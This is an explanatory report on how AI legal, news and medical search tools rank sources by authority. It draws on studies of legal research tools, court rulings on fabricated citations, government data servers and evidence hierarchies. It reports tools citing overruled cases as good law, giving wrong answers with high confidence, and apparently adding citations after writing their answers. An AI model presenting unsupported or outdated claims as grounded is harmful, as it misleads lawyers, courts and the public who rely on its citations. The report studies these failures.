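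A reader cannot tell from the text of case 1 that it has lost its force. Its status depends on case 3, and on whether case 3 was a valid decision. If the court in case 3 had gone against a binding precedent without the power to do so, case 1 would still stand. Lawyers trace these chains with citators, services that record how later decisions have treated each case.

Di Florio and colleagues did not test their theoretical framework on real case collections. The framework also takes as given which earlier cases are relevant. Deciding this may be the hardest step, since lawyers spend much of their time arguing over whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

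### When the highest source lacks the answer

A system that always preferred the highest-ranking source would often return the wrong document. South Korea's fire-safety rules have four levels: an Act, an Enforcement Decree, an Enforcement Rule and technical standards. The Act sets out general principles and delegates details, such as numerical thresholds and installation specifications, to the lower levels. A question about how much equipment a building needs may closely match the Act's wording, but the figure is in a technical standard. The Act still outranks the standard, which has force because the Act delegated the matter. A good answer would therefore cite the standard for the figure and the Act for its legal force.

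Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a test from 131 of these statutes and regulations, split into 4,467 provisions. They added 876 questions that people had asked the National Fire Agency, along with the provisions its officers cited in reply.

One person asked how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open-air corridor. The answer helps determine whether the storey counts as "windowless" and so needs extensive equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree classes a storey as windowless if its qualifying openings total no more than a thirtieth of the floor area. For the definition of floor area, it refers to the decree under the Building Act, which measures from the centrelines of the walls. A system that only moved up and down the hierarchy would miss this link between two decrees at the same level.

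The researchers tested whether following such links improves retrieval. They began with the provisions that an embedding model scored highest and gave a bonus to every provision that these cite:

new score = s + β × b × (1 − s)

*s* is the provision's original similarity score, *b* is the bonus and *β* sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus is larger if the citing provisions scored well, and smaller if they cite many others or if many provisions cite the provision itself. The factor (1 − s) gives most of the benefit to provisions whose wording is unlike the question's.

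The share of relevant provisions in the top ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a stronger one. Chae and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, but even the best system left out nearly half of the relevant provisions. Keyword matching alone found 23.4%.

The researchers also tested models on incomplete chains. They used GPT-4o to generate 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions, then gave the models only one of the two. The correct answer was that the question could not be answered from the information given. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters chose it 43% to 54% of the time. With both provisions, all five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly.

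This scoring is a little harsh, since it marked a model wrong even if the model recalled the missing rule from training. The models could often do this, and got 56% to 67% right with no documents. But an answer from memory has no source to cite, and the recalled rule may be out of date. In 2022 Korea split its fire-safety code into two new ones. Chae and colleagues report that search engines still often rank pages from the old code highest because those pages have more clicks.

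The EU regulation on the European Small Claims Procedure also delegates to national law, leaving each country to choose which of its courts hears the claims. Somebody in Finland who wants to know where to file needs to check Finnish law, which gives these cases to the Helsinki District Court.

Even a passage from a constitution can be useless without its context. De Martim gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that lists religious entities and temples. The item imposes no rule by itself, because the prohibition on taxing them is in the text that introduces it. A retriever that returned only the item would omit the prohibition.

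### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested how well commercial legal AI tools handle American law. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, publicly preregistered their 202 questions on 22 March 2024, before collecting results, so they could not later pick the questions that made the tools look worst.

Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on place or time, such as those about disagreements between appeal courts or overruled cases. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

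Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three products that use RAG. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw, from Thomson Reuters, both search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only the company's own guides, which are secondary commentary written by its lawyers. For comparison, they also put the questions to GPT-4 without any search.

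They graded every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then, if it was, for whether its citations supported it. These are their categories, with examples of answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Citation | Overall label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded (valid reference to a relevant source) | Accurate | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right |
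| Correct | Misgrounded (source does not support the claim or does not apply) | Hallucinated | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
| Correct | Ungrounded (no source) | Incomplete | Yes, with no citation |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated | No such right exists |
| Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete | "I cannot answer that question" |

"Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in computer science, where it usually means faithful to the documents the system retrieved. If a question is about Ohio and the tool accurately summarises a case that applies only in Texas, the answer is misgrounded. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper, proposes judging each claim in an answer this way. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original overall label 85.4% of the time.

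These are the results for the three legal products:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of them. But Westlaw and Practical Law declined more questions or left out citations, and once the researchers set those answers aside, neither was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. By the figures in the table, nearly half of Practical Law's complete answers were hallucinated. Limiting the tool to expert commentary seems to have made it answer less often without making its answers much more reliable. Westlaw's rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to include an error.

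Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions because the vendors had advertised tools that avoided hallucinations. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary use.

### How the tools broke the order of authority

Some of the errors broke the rules on courts and precedent. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not cited the decision. Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case as good law and cited as support the later case that overruled it. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing the state supreme court decision that struck it down.

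In another answer, Lexis+ AI reported that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled what an employee must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim. But it cited a decision that had settled the point, alongside older lower-court rulings that went the other way. Under the rule that Di Florio and colleagues formalised, that decision resolved the conflict.

In the best-known example, Lexis+ AI was asked which standard courts use to review abortion regulations under the US Constitution. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and replaced the test with one that is much easier for a state to pass. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* test, and repeated that description as current law. *Reynolds* is a real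 case that no court had overturned and that LexisNexis's own citator marked positively, so checking that the cited case exists and still stands would not have caught the error.

The researchers ran that question before they built the benchmark, so it is not part of the 17%. But the benchmark included a similar question, and Ask Practical Law AI answered with the overruled test. It cited three guides that all discuss the overruling, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

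Westlaw's tool sometimes made a less visible error, stating a rule from an overruled case without a citation. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, the ranking affected which citations readers saw but not which cases the model used, so the least reliable statements were the hardest to check.

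Sources that did not apply, such as overruled cases or those from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 23% from Westlaw and 34% from Practical Law. Given each tool's overall error rate, that is 6% to 8% of all its answers, or roughly 12 to 15 questions. These are the errors that a better ranking of authority could most directly prevent.

Ranking sources by authority would do less to fix Westlaw's most common problem, faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. The tool had often found a relevant case and then misread it, sometimes reporting the opposite of what the court held. In one answer, it attributed a policy to the court when the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*, had announced it. The opinion mentioned the policy only as part of the facts. A ranking that gives a whole opinion one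 level of authority can't prevent this kind of mistake.

The tools also got some difficult points right. One question relied on a Supreme Court case to assume a six-year deadline for a type of whistleblower claim. Lexis+ AI explained that this was wrong because Congress had since amended the statute, and it cited the updated section.

### The vendors' replies

LexisNexis disputed the results. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in a statement published by Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers, that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination and that a new version of Lexis+ AI, released in late April 2024, addressed many of the problems. He also said that the product delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that the user can click through to each linked source. That claim is compatible with the *Casey* example, in which the link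 did lead to a real case, but it means much less than most readers would assume.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, so the researchers first published without it. When the company later gave them access, the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. The article also quotes a critic who complains that neither vendor has made its internal data public. It advises caution in applying the study now because LexisNexis has since released Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters a new version of CoCounsel (August 2025).

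### The Vals report

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, published a more favourable comparison in October 2025. It tested three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT against lawyers who did the research without AI. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reports 210 questions, while Vals AI's *VLAIR* page lists 200. The tests ran during the first three weeks of July 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

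Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness 40%, and suitability for sending to a client or colleague 10%. The legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, and the lawyers 71%. On authoritativeness the legal tools scored 76% and ChatGPT 70%, a gap that Vals AI attributes to the legal tools' access to proprietary databases. All the products scored lower on questions that covered several states, by 11 points compared with questions about a single state. Lawyers still did better in about a third of the question categories, particularly where they had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

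The 80% is not comparable with the 65% for Lexis+ AI in the Stanford study. Vals AI scored accuracy separately from citations, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if a valid source supported it. The questions and products also differed.

The authoritativeness score also appears to treat primary and secondary sources alike. The criterion, as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), requires "relevant and valid primary and/or secondary law sources", so an answer that cited a handbook on a point that a statute settles could apparently earn full marks. The six-point gap is evidence that the specialist tools found better support for their answers, but not that they ranked their sources properly.

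Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest vendors, did not take part in the benchmark, and neither gave LawSites a reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew its product before publication, and later said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. The report therefore can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved.

### Evidence from 2026

Much of the public evidence on the newer Westlaw tools comes from court cases. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real cases but included false quotations and misleading arguments, and the court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying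 legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

That paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count depends on how many lawyers and litigants use AI and how closely judges check, as well as how often the tools fail. The rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

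John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested whether general AI assistants apply a later statute over older case law. In early 2026 they gave GPT-5.2, Perplexity and Meta AI 60 short problems in Indian contract law, with the names of the original cases removed. Ten concerned a 2018 amendment on specific performance, a court order that makes somebody carry out a contract. Judges used to have discretion to refuse such an order, but the amendment made it the normal remedy, with some exceptions.

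On 20 problems about how contracts are formed, the assistants were right 80% to 100% of the time. On the ten about the amendment, GPT-5.2 got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Meta AI gave a wrong answer while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 31.7% of all 60 problems, compared with 15% for Perplexity and 6.7% for GPT-5.2.

John and colleagues suggest that the assistants had learned from so many pre-2018 judgments that these outweighed the amendment. This is plausible, but the researchers used only the public versions of the products and could not look inside them. Ten problems are also too few to rank the three products reliably.

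Some of the ten may not have had a settled answer. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then withdrew that ruling in late 2024. John and colleagues wanted the assistants to flag the uncertainty, but their prompt told each one to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

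## Official texts, publishers' editions and copies

A judgment or statute usually exists in an official version, publishers' editions and copies on other websites. The wording is normally the same in all of them, so ranking a supreme court above a county court doesn't help to rank the versions. Some legal systems have separate rules for ranking versions, and the government's own copy doesn't always come first.

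### Rules that rank versions of the same text

Congress passes laws one act at a time, and the United States Code rearranges them by subject into titles, such as Title 23 on highways. Section 204 of *Title 1—General Provisions* gives these titles two levels of authority. A title that Congress has not itself enacted as a statute is prima facie evidence of the law, so a court accepts its wording unless somebody shows that the original act reads differently. If Congress has enacted the title, its text is "legal evidence" of the law, and a court need not check it against the original acts.

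Congress has enacted 27 titles of the U.S. Code as law in their own right, about half the Code. They include highways, crimes and copyright, but not Title 42, which contains the Social Security Act. Web addresses don't show which titles are enacted, so a retrieval system would need a list of them to know which pages it can quote without qualification. For most questions, the Code is the right source to cite even if the title hasn't been enacted. The original act is worth fetching when an answer depends on the exact words of an unenacted title.

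The official edition is also out of date by design, because each edition is evidence of the law only up to a fixed day, just before the first session of Congress it doesn't cover. Someone asking about last month's amendment needs the new act or an edition that a publisher has updated since.

The European Union ranks versions of its legal acts by medium. In 2007 the Court of Justice held that putting an EU act online did not count as publishing it, because no EU rule gave the online text that status. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, this ruling led to a 2013 regulation that made the electronic edition of the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a valid form of publication. That edition is now the only authentic one, except when a computer failure forces the EU to publish on paper.

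Such failures affected three issues, in December 2013, July 2014 and October 2019. The electronic versions of these issues became the authentic texts on 14 March 2024 under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/741* (2024), which provides that the electronic version replaces the printed one once the systems are working again. An archived copy of EUR-Lex's *Official Journal* page lists the three issues as having legal value only on paper. An AI system that relied on that page would get the answer wrong despite having an official source on the right subject.

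England gives first place to a publisher. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction* (2012), the Lord Chief Justice told lawyers which version of a judgment to cite in court:

1. The official Law Reports, if the case is in them.
2. The Weekly Law Reports or the All England Law Reports.
3. A specialist series in which qualified lawyers write the reports and add a headnote (a summary of the decision).
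4. Any other published report.
5. The official transcript, if nobody has reported the case.

A charity, the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), publishes the official Law Reports. The stated reason for preferring them in English courts is that they are the most authoritative and include a summary of the lawyers' arguments. The court's own transcript ranks below the published reports but above the text that judges hand down on the day, which they may revise afterwards. Oxford Law Faculty's *Law Reports*, a guide for students, explains that the judgment itself should generally be the same in every series, while the headnote and other added material differ. The English order therefore mostly ranks the editorial material around a judgment.

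A lawyer may depart from the order if one report is fuller than another or the reports differ, but must tell the court why. Many lawyers seem not to follow the order at all. ICLR's *Citation of authorities* quotes an appeal judge who complained in 2019 that lawyers had "almost wholly ignored" the direction and handed in printouts of cases that were in the official reports.

### Checking AI citations against published sources

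The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), usually called *Ayinde*, is the leading English judgment on lawyers who submit unchecked AI output. The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. They gave four examples of such sources, without ranking them: the government's legislation database, the National Archives database of judgments, the official Law Reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

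Mr Ayinde wanted his council to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. His barrister's written argument cited a case called *El Gendi v Camden*, which does not exist. The reference number attached to it belongs to a real judgment about whether a charity owed business rates, so a program that only checked whether the number led to a real judgment would have accepted the citation. The argument also stated that the Housing Act 1996 requires councils to provide accommodation during a review. The Act uses the word "may", so checking the official text would have caught the mistake.

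Reference numbers can also be misleading when the case is real. The 2012 direction names BAILII, a free website, as a place to find official transcripts. BAILII assigned its own "non-authoritative" numbers to some older judgments, and judgments from different divisions of the High Court can share the same one. A citation checker therefore has to match the name, court and number, and then compare the claim with the judgment.

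Other courts have adopted similar rules. The Irish Courts Service's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI* announced two directions that took effect on 1 September 2026. The High Court's direction requires lawyers to verify every authority and quotation in their submissions independently, using authoritative sources, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142*. Under Northern Ireland's direction, which takes effect on 6 January 2027, checking AI material with another AI system will not be enough, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*. In England, an advisory body recommended new rules in October 2026, but the proposal would leave lawyers' responsibility for accuracy under their existing duties, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

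### What publishers add

A legal publisher's most valuable addition is its citator, which tracks how later decisions treat a judgment. The two main American citators are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. Both depend on editorial choices, and their results don't match exactly. In June 2026, Shepard's listed 289 later decisions citing *Mata v. Avianca* and KeyCite listed 265, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

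*Mata* shows why editing matters. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. He attached one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the fake case into their databases, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer.

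The official opinion still includes the fake case, as it should. A retrieval system that extracts the file's text might lose the watermark and keep several paragraphs that read like a federal appeals court decision. The publisher's edition is safer here, even though the court's copy is the authentic one.

Both companies now place a notice above any decision that discusses suspected fabrications, and they try to remove links from the fake citations. Their systems have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same number, the same problem as in *El Gendi*. Lexis is introducing a warning symbol and plans to label each fabrication by type, such as a fictional quotation from a real case.

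The UNC librarian also compared how many decisions each company had flagged by early June 2026 with a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin:

| List | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three lists may use different criteria, but most of the gap is in state courts, where Westlaw had flagged fewer than half as many cases as Charlotin had recorded. A missing warning is therefore weaker evidence on a state case than on a federal one. All three lists also leave out any invention that the court didn't notice.

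A headnote is useful to a retrieval system because it summarizes in a paragraph a conclusion that a judgment may take 40 pages to reach, and a question is more likely to match the headnote than the full text. But the law reporter wrote it, not the judge, so a system should treat it as secondary commentary and never quote it as the court's words.

### What publishers cost

*Ayinde* is free to read on the National Archives website, but under the 2012 direction lawyers should cite the Weekly Law Reports version unless the case is in the official Law Reports. Visitors must subscribe or register to read the publisher's full page on the case, ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), and registered users get three law reports a month. ICLR also asks visitors to its page for the direction, *Practice Direction (Citation of Authorities) (2012)* (2012), to subscribe or register,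 although the judiciary offers the text free.

Paywalls limit both what an AI system can search and what its readers can check. A general assistant with no licence can't search a publisher's database, which may be part of why Vals AI found that specialist tools with proprietary databases cited better authority than ChatGPT. Even when a tool has a licence, a reader without a subscription may be unable to open the source it cites. For example, a tenant facing eviction probably can't check an answer that cites Westlaw, although a lawyer whose firm pays for it can. Ask Practical Law AI left many questions unanswered, which suggests that relying on one publisher's library also limits what a tool can answer.

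### When the official text should come first

If the user wants a fact that the issuing body created by publishing the text, such as a speed limit set by a legislature, the AI system should rank the official text first. It has the exact wording, and anyone can open it. If the user asks what has happened to the text since, the publisher's edition is the safer source.

Suppose the driver from the earlier example asks what the limit is on the highway. The system should quote the traffic code from the legislature's website. If she asks whether a court has struck that section down, a publisher's annotated edition would list any such decision. The system should use the edition to find the decision, then open and cite the official copy. If it can't open the decision, it should cite the publisher's note and make clear that it is a note.

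There are exceptions. A lawyer filing in an English court needs the published report. When the official edition is months behind, a publisher's updated text is better, as long as the answer gives the date through which that text is current. As the *Casey* example showed, a citator's positive signal doesn't cover every point in a case.

If the two versions differ in wording, the system needs to apply the legal rule on versions, such as section 204, and should show the user the discrepancy. Some discrepancies are copying errors. The 2012 direction requires lawyers to satisfy themselves that an electronic copy is not "garbled". In cases of doubt, the court relies on the printed report unless its editor has certified that the electronic version corrects an error. Systems that extract text from scanned pages could use a similar check.

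### Government servers for AI tools

An AI tool can't use official text that it can't reach. In FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* (February 2026), Luke Keller, the US Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, points out that much of the bureau's data reaches the public through indirect sources, and that language models amplify this problem.

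Several agencies are responding with servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server queries a database at a model's request and returns the result. In January 2026, the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes the US Code, opened a public preview of an MCP server for GovInfo, its collection of statutes, congressional documents and other federal publications. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the server returns the same response to a given request regardless of which model sends it, and the first release offers only basic search and retrieval.

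GPO's server solves part of the problem. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* notes that users have to connect the server to their own AI tool, and that GPO can't control how well the model interprets the documents. GPO's PDF of section 204 carries a digital attestation that nobody has altered the file since GPO released it, but the attestation doesn't cover what a model writes after reading the file. The Census Bureau's server is also public, but it doesn't yet include all of the bureau's data, and Keller calls MCP "one of many answers".

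The evidence that these servers help comes mainly from a federal pilot by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. They were fellows of the US Digital Corps, a government technology programme. They built MCP servers for two datasets: CDC PLACES, which contains local health estimates, and USAspending, which records federal spending. FedScoop reports that in initial tests ChatGPT and Gemini answered 0% of questions about USAspending correctly and 2.1% of those about PLACES. With the servers, accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets. (The fellows' announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), puts the improvement at "by 95%". Read literally, that would take 2.1% to only about 4%, so it is probably loose wording for the same result.)

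In a public demonstration, Mendoza asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, for the PLACES figure on how many adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, slept too little in 2018. Without the server, Claude searched the web, failed to reach the dataset, and explained how the user could get the figure. With the server, it gave the figure at once, with a confidence interval and the county's population. Mendoza described this as representative of the results on the other questions.

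If so, the pilot shows convincingly that the models had lacked access to the data and could use it once they had it. It also suggests that some of the initial near-total failure was models admitting they couldn't find a number, which is much better than inventing one.

The pilot shows much less about ranking sources. Mendoza's question named the dataset, so Claude did not have to identify the CDC as the right authority or choose between its figure and a different one on a health blog. Each question in the comparison that FedScoop reproduces ran ten times, which tests a model's consistency but does not add variety to the questions. That comparison also used Claude, while the near-zero figures came from ChatGPT and Gemini, so the "before" and "after" percentages may describe different models. Looking up a number is easier than reading a statute, so the 95% does not show how well a model will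 do with GovInfo.

Other governments are trying the same approach. GovInsider's *Using MCPs to close the trust gap between LLMs and open data* describes pilots using a dataset on parliamentary amendments in Brazil and national energy statistics in Uruguay.

### Copies of news articles

A news article may appear on its publisher's site, on a portal such as Yahoo News that has paid to republish it, and on sites that copied it, but news has no equivalent of section 204. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could find the original, and CJR published the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

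The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok 3, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each query asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes after identifying the article correctly.

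Some tools linked to copies even when the AI company had a deal with the publisher. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. CJR gives only examples, so it is unclear how common this was. A deal also didn't guarantee that a tool would find the article at all. ChatGPT identified one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one.

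Blocking AI crawlers did not keep articles out of answers either. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited one of its articles as republished on Yahoo News. A search tool could group identical articles and link to the original, but it may be able to read only the copy if the publisher blocks the tool's crawler. A licensed copy may be just as accurate, but it may never receive corrections made to the original.

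The test is harsh in one way, because people rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. The researchers also ran each query only once, and AI companies have since replaced most of these models.

A larger study later that year, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini gave more than half of the badly sourced answers. The broadcasters benefit from being credited for their reporting, so they may have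 judged sourcing more strictly than other readers would.

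## How medicine ranks evidence, and what language models do with the ranking

Medicine ranks evidence by how researchers gathered it. In a 2025 test, the best language model matched the conclusions of expert reviews on 62% of questions, and models did worse when the evidence was weak. Developers have since built the ranking into medical search systems, but only a small part of the improvement clearly comes from the ranking. AI tools also often miss that a journal has withdrawn a paper, which is the most drastic change in a study's standing.

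### The evidence hierarchy

Suppose a company claims that its herbal supplement prevents colds. The evidence could come from any of six levels, which usually appear as a pyramid with the weakest at the bottom. From the bottom up, they are:

1. Expert opinion. A herbalist is convinced that the supplement works. She may remember her successes better than her failures, and nobody else can check how she formed her view.
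2. Case reports. A doctor describes ten patients who took the supplement and stayed well. Others can check the records, but the patients might have stayed well anyway.
3. Case-control studies. Researchers ask people who caught colds and people who didn't whether they took the supplement. This adds a comparison, but people's memories may depend on whether they fell ill.
4. Cohort studies. Researchers record who takes the supplement, then follow everyone and count the colds. Faulty memory matters less, but people who buy supplements may also sleep more or smoke less. Researchers call this problem confounding.
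5. Randomised controlled trials. Chance decides who gets the supplement and who gets a dummy pill, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.
6. Systematic reviews. Researchers find all the trials by a fixed procedure, assess them and often pool the results. This makes a fluke less likely and stops anyone from citing only the trials they like.

Trials have overturned medical advice based on cohort studies. Cohort studies had suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause greatly reduced heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with more than 16,000 participants, found that a common combination of hormones slightly increased it. The results differed partly because the women in the cohort studies who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with.

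### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

The pyramid ranks study designs, but a careful cohort study can be more reliable than a careless trial. The most widely used method that accounts for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its users include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a non-profit whose volunteers write systematic reviews. Reviewers rate all the evidence for each outcome separately, so a drug may have strong evidence that it lowers blood pressure and weak evidence that it prevents strokes.

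GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, such as cohort and case-control studies, starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating and three to raise it:

| Reason | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Patients knew which treatment they had and rated their own pain |
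| Inconsistency | Down | Some trials find a benefit and others find harm, for no clear reason |
| Indirectness | Down | The trials enrolled young men, but the question is about elderly women |
| Imprecision | Down | So few patients had strokes that the result fits both benefit and harm |
| Publication bias | Down | The only published trials are small, favourable and company-funded |
| Large effect | Up | The risk at least doubles or halves |
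| Dose-response | Up | The risk rises steadily with the dose |
| Confounding that works against the result | Up | Sicker patients got the treatment and still did better |

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. A large effect raises it by one level, and a very large one, such as a fivefold change in risk, by two. Reviewers rarely raise the rating of studies that have serious flaws. Under a newer option, observational studies can start at high if reviewers assess their bias with a detailed tool. The lack of randomisation then usually lowers their rating by two levels, so most still end up at low.

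A guideline panel decides how strongly to recommend a treatment by considering the certainty rating, the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. GRADE recommendations are either strong or conditional, and their strength can differ from the certainty of the evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) includes an example from the American Heart Association, which has its own scales. The association's recommendation of a type of heart scan for some patients with chest pain has the highest level of evidence (A) but only moderate strength (class IIa). A panel may also strongly recommend an emergency treatment on weak evidence if patients will probably die without it. An AI system that reports a "strong recommendation" as "strong evidence" is therefore wrong, even if it cites the right guideline.

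### A cohort study that beats a trial

Suppose somebody asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, and a system retrieves one cohort study and one randomised trial.

For the cohort study *Mortality in relation to smoking* (2004), Richard Doll and colleagues followed 34,439 male British doctors from 1951 to 2001. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.17 of every 1,000 lifelong non-smokers and 2.49 of every 1,000 smokers, about 15 times as many. The rate was 1.31 for men who smoked fewer than 15 cigarettes a day, 2.33 for 15 to 24, and 4.17 for 25 or more.

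Geoffrey Rose and Linda Colwell's *Randomised controlled trial of anti-smoking advice* (1992) reported on 1,445 middle-aged male smokers in London, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive advice to quit. After 20 years, the advised group had 11% fewer lung cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GRADE ranks the cohort study above the trial, reversing the pyramid's order, which might lead a reader to conclude that smoking makes little difference. The trial starts at high and loses a level for indirectness, because it tested advice and not smoking itself. Some of the advised men kept smoking and some of the others quit. It loses at least one more level for imprecision, because few of the men developed lung cancer, so it ends at low or below. The cohort study starts at low, gains two levels for the fifteenfold difference, and ends at high. The steady rise with the number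 of cigarettes adds confidence. Confounding is also an unlikely explanation, because a hidden trait that caused the cancers would have to be at least 15 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

The trial was not badly run. It is poor evidence on this particular question, which a label such as "randomised trial" can't show.

### The case against hierarchies

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) that medicine should stop using evidence hierarchies, including the most sophisticated ones. One objection is that a study's reliability depends on many details, such as its size and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and a ranking of study designs ignores most of them. Another is that a ranking doesn't tell reviewers how to combine evidence from different levels. Reviewers who use only the top level discard relevant evidence,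 while those who use every level need weights, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Defenders reply that the hierarchy is a default. Of two equally well-run studies, the randomised one is less likely to mislead, but no sensible reviewer thinks every trial beats every cohort study, and GRADE exists to handle the exceptions. Without a default, reviewers could also more easily favour studies whose results they liked. These replies seem right for reviewers who read the studies. They are much weaker for a search system that stores only each paper's type and so ranks papers in the way Stegenga attacked.

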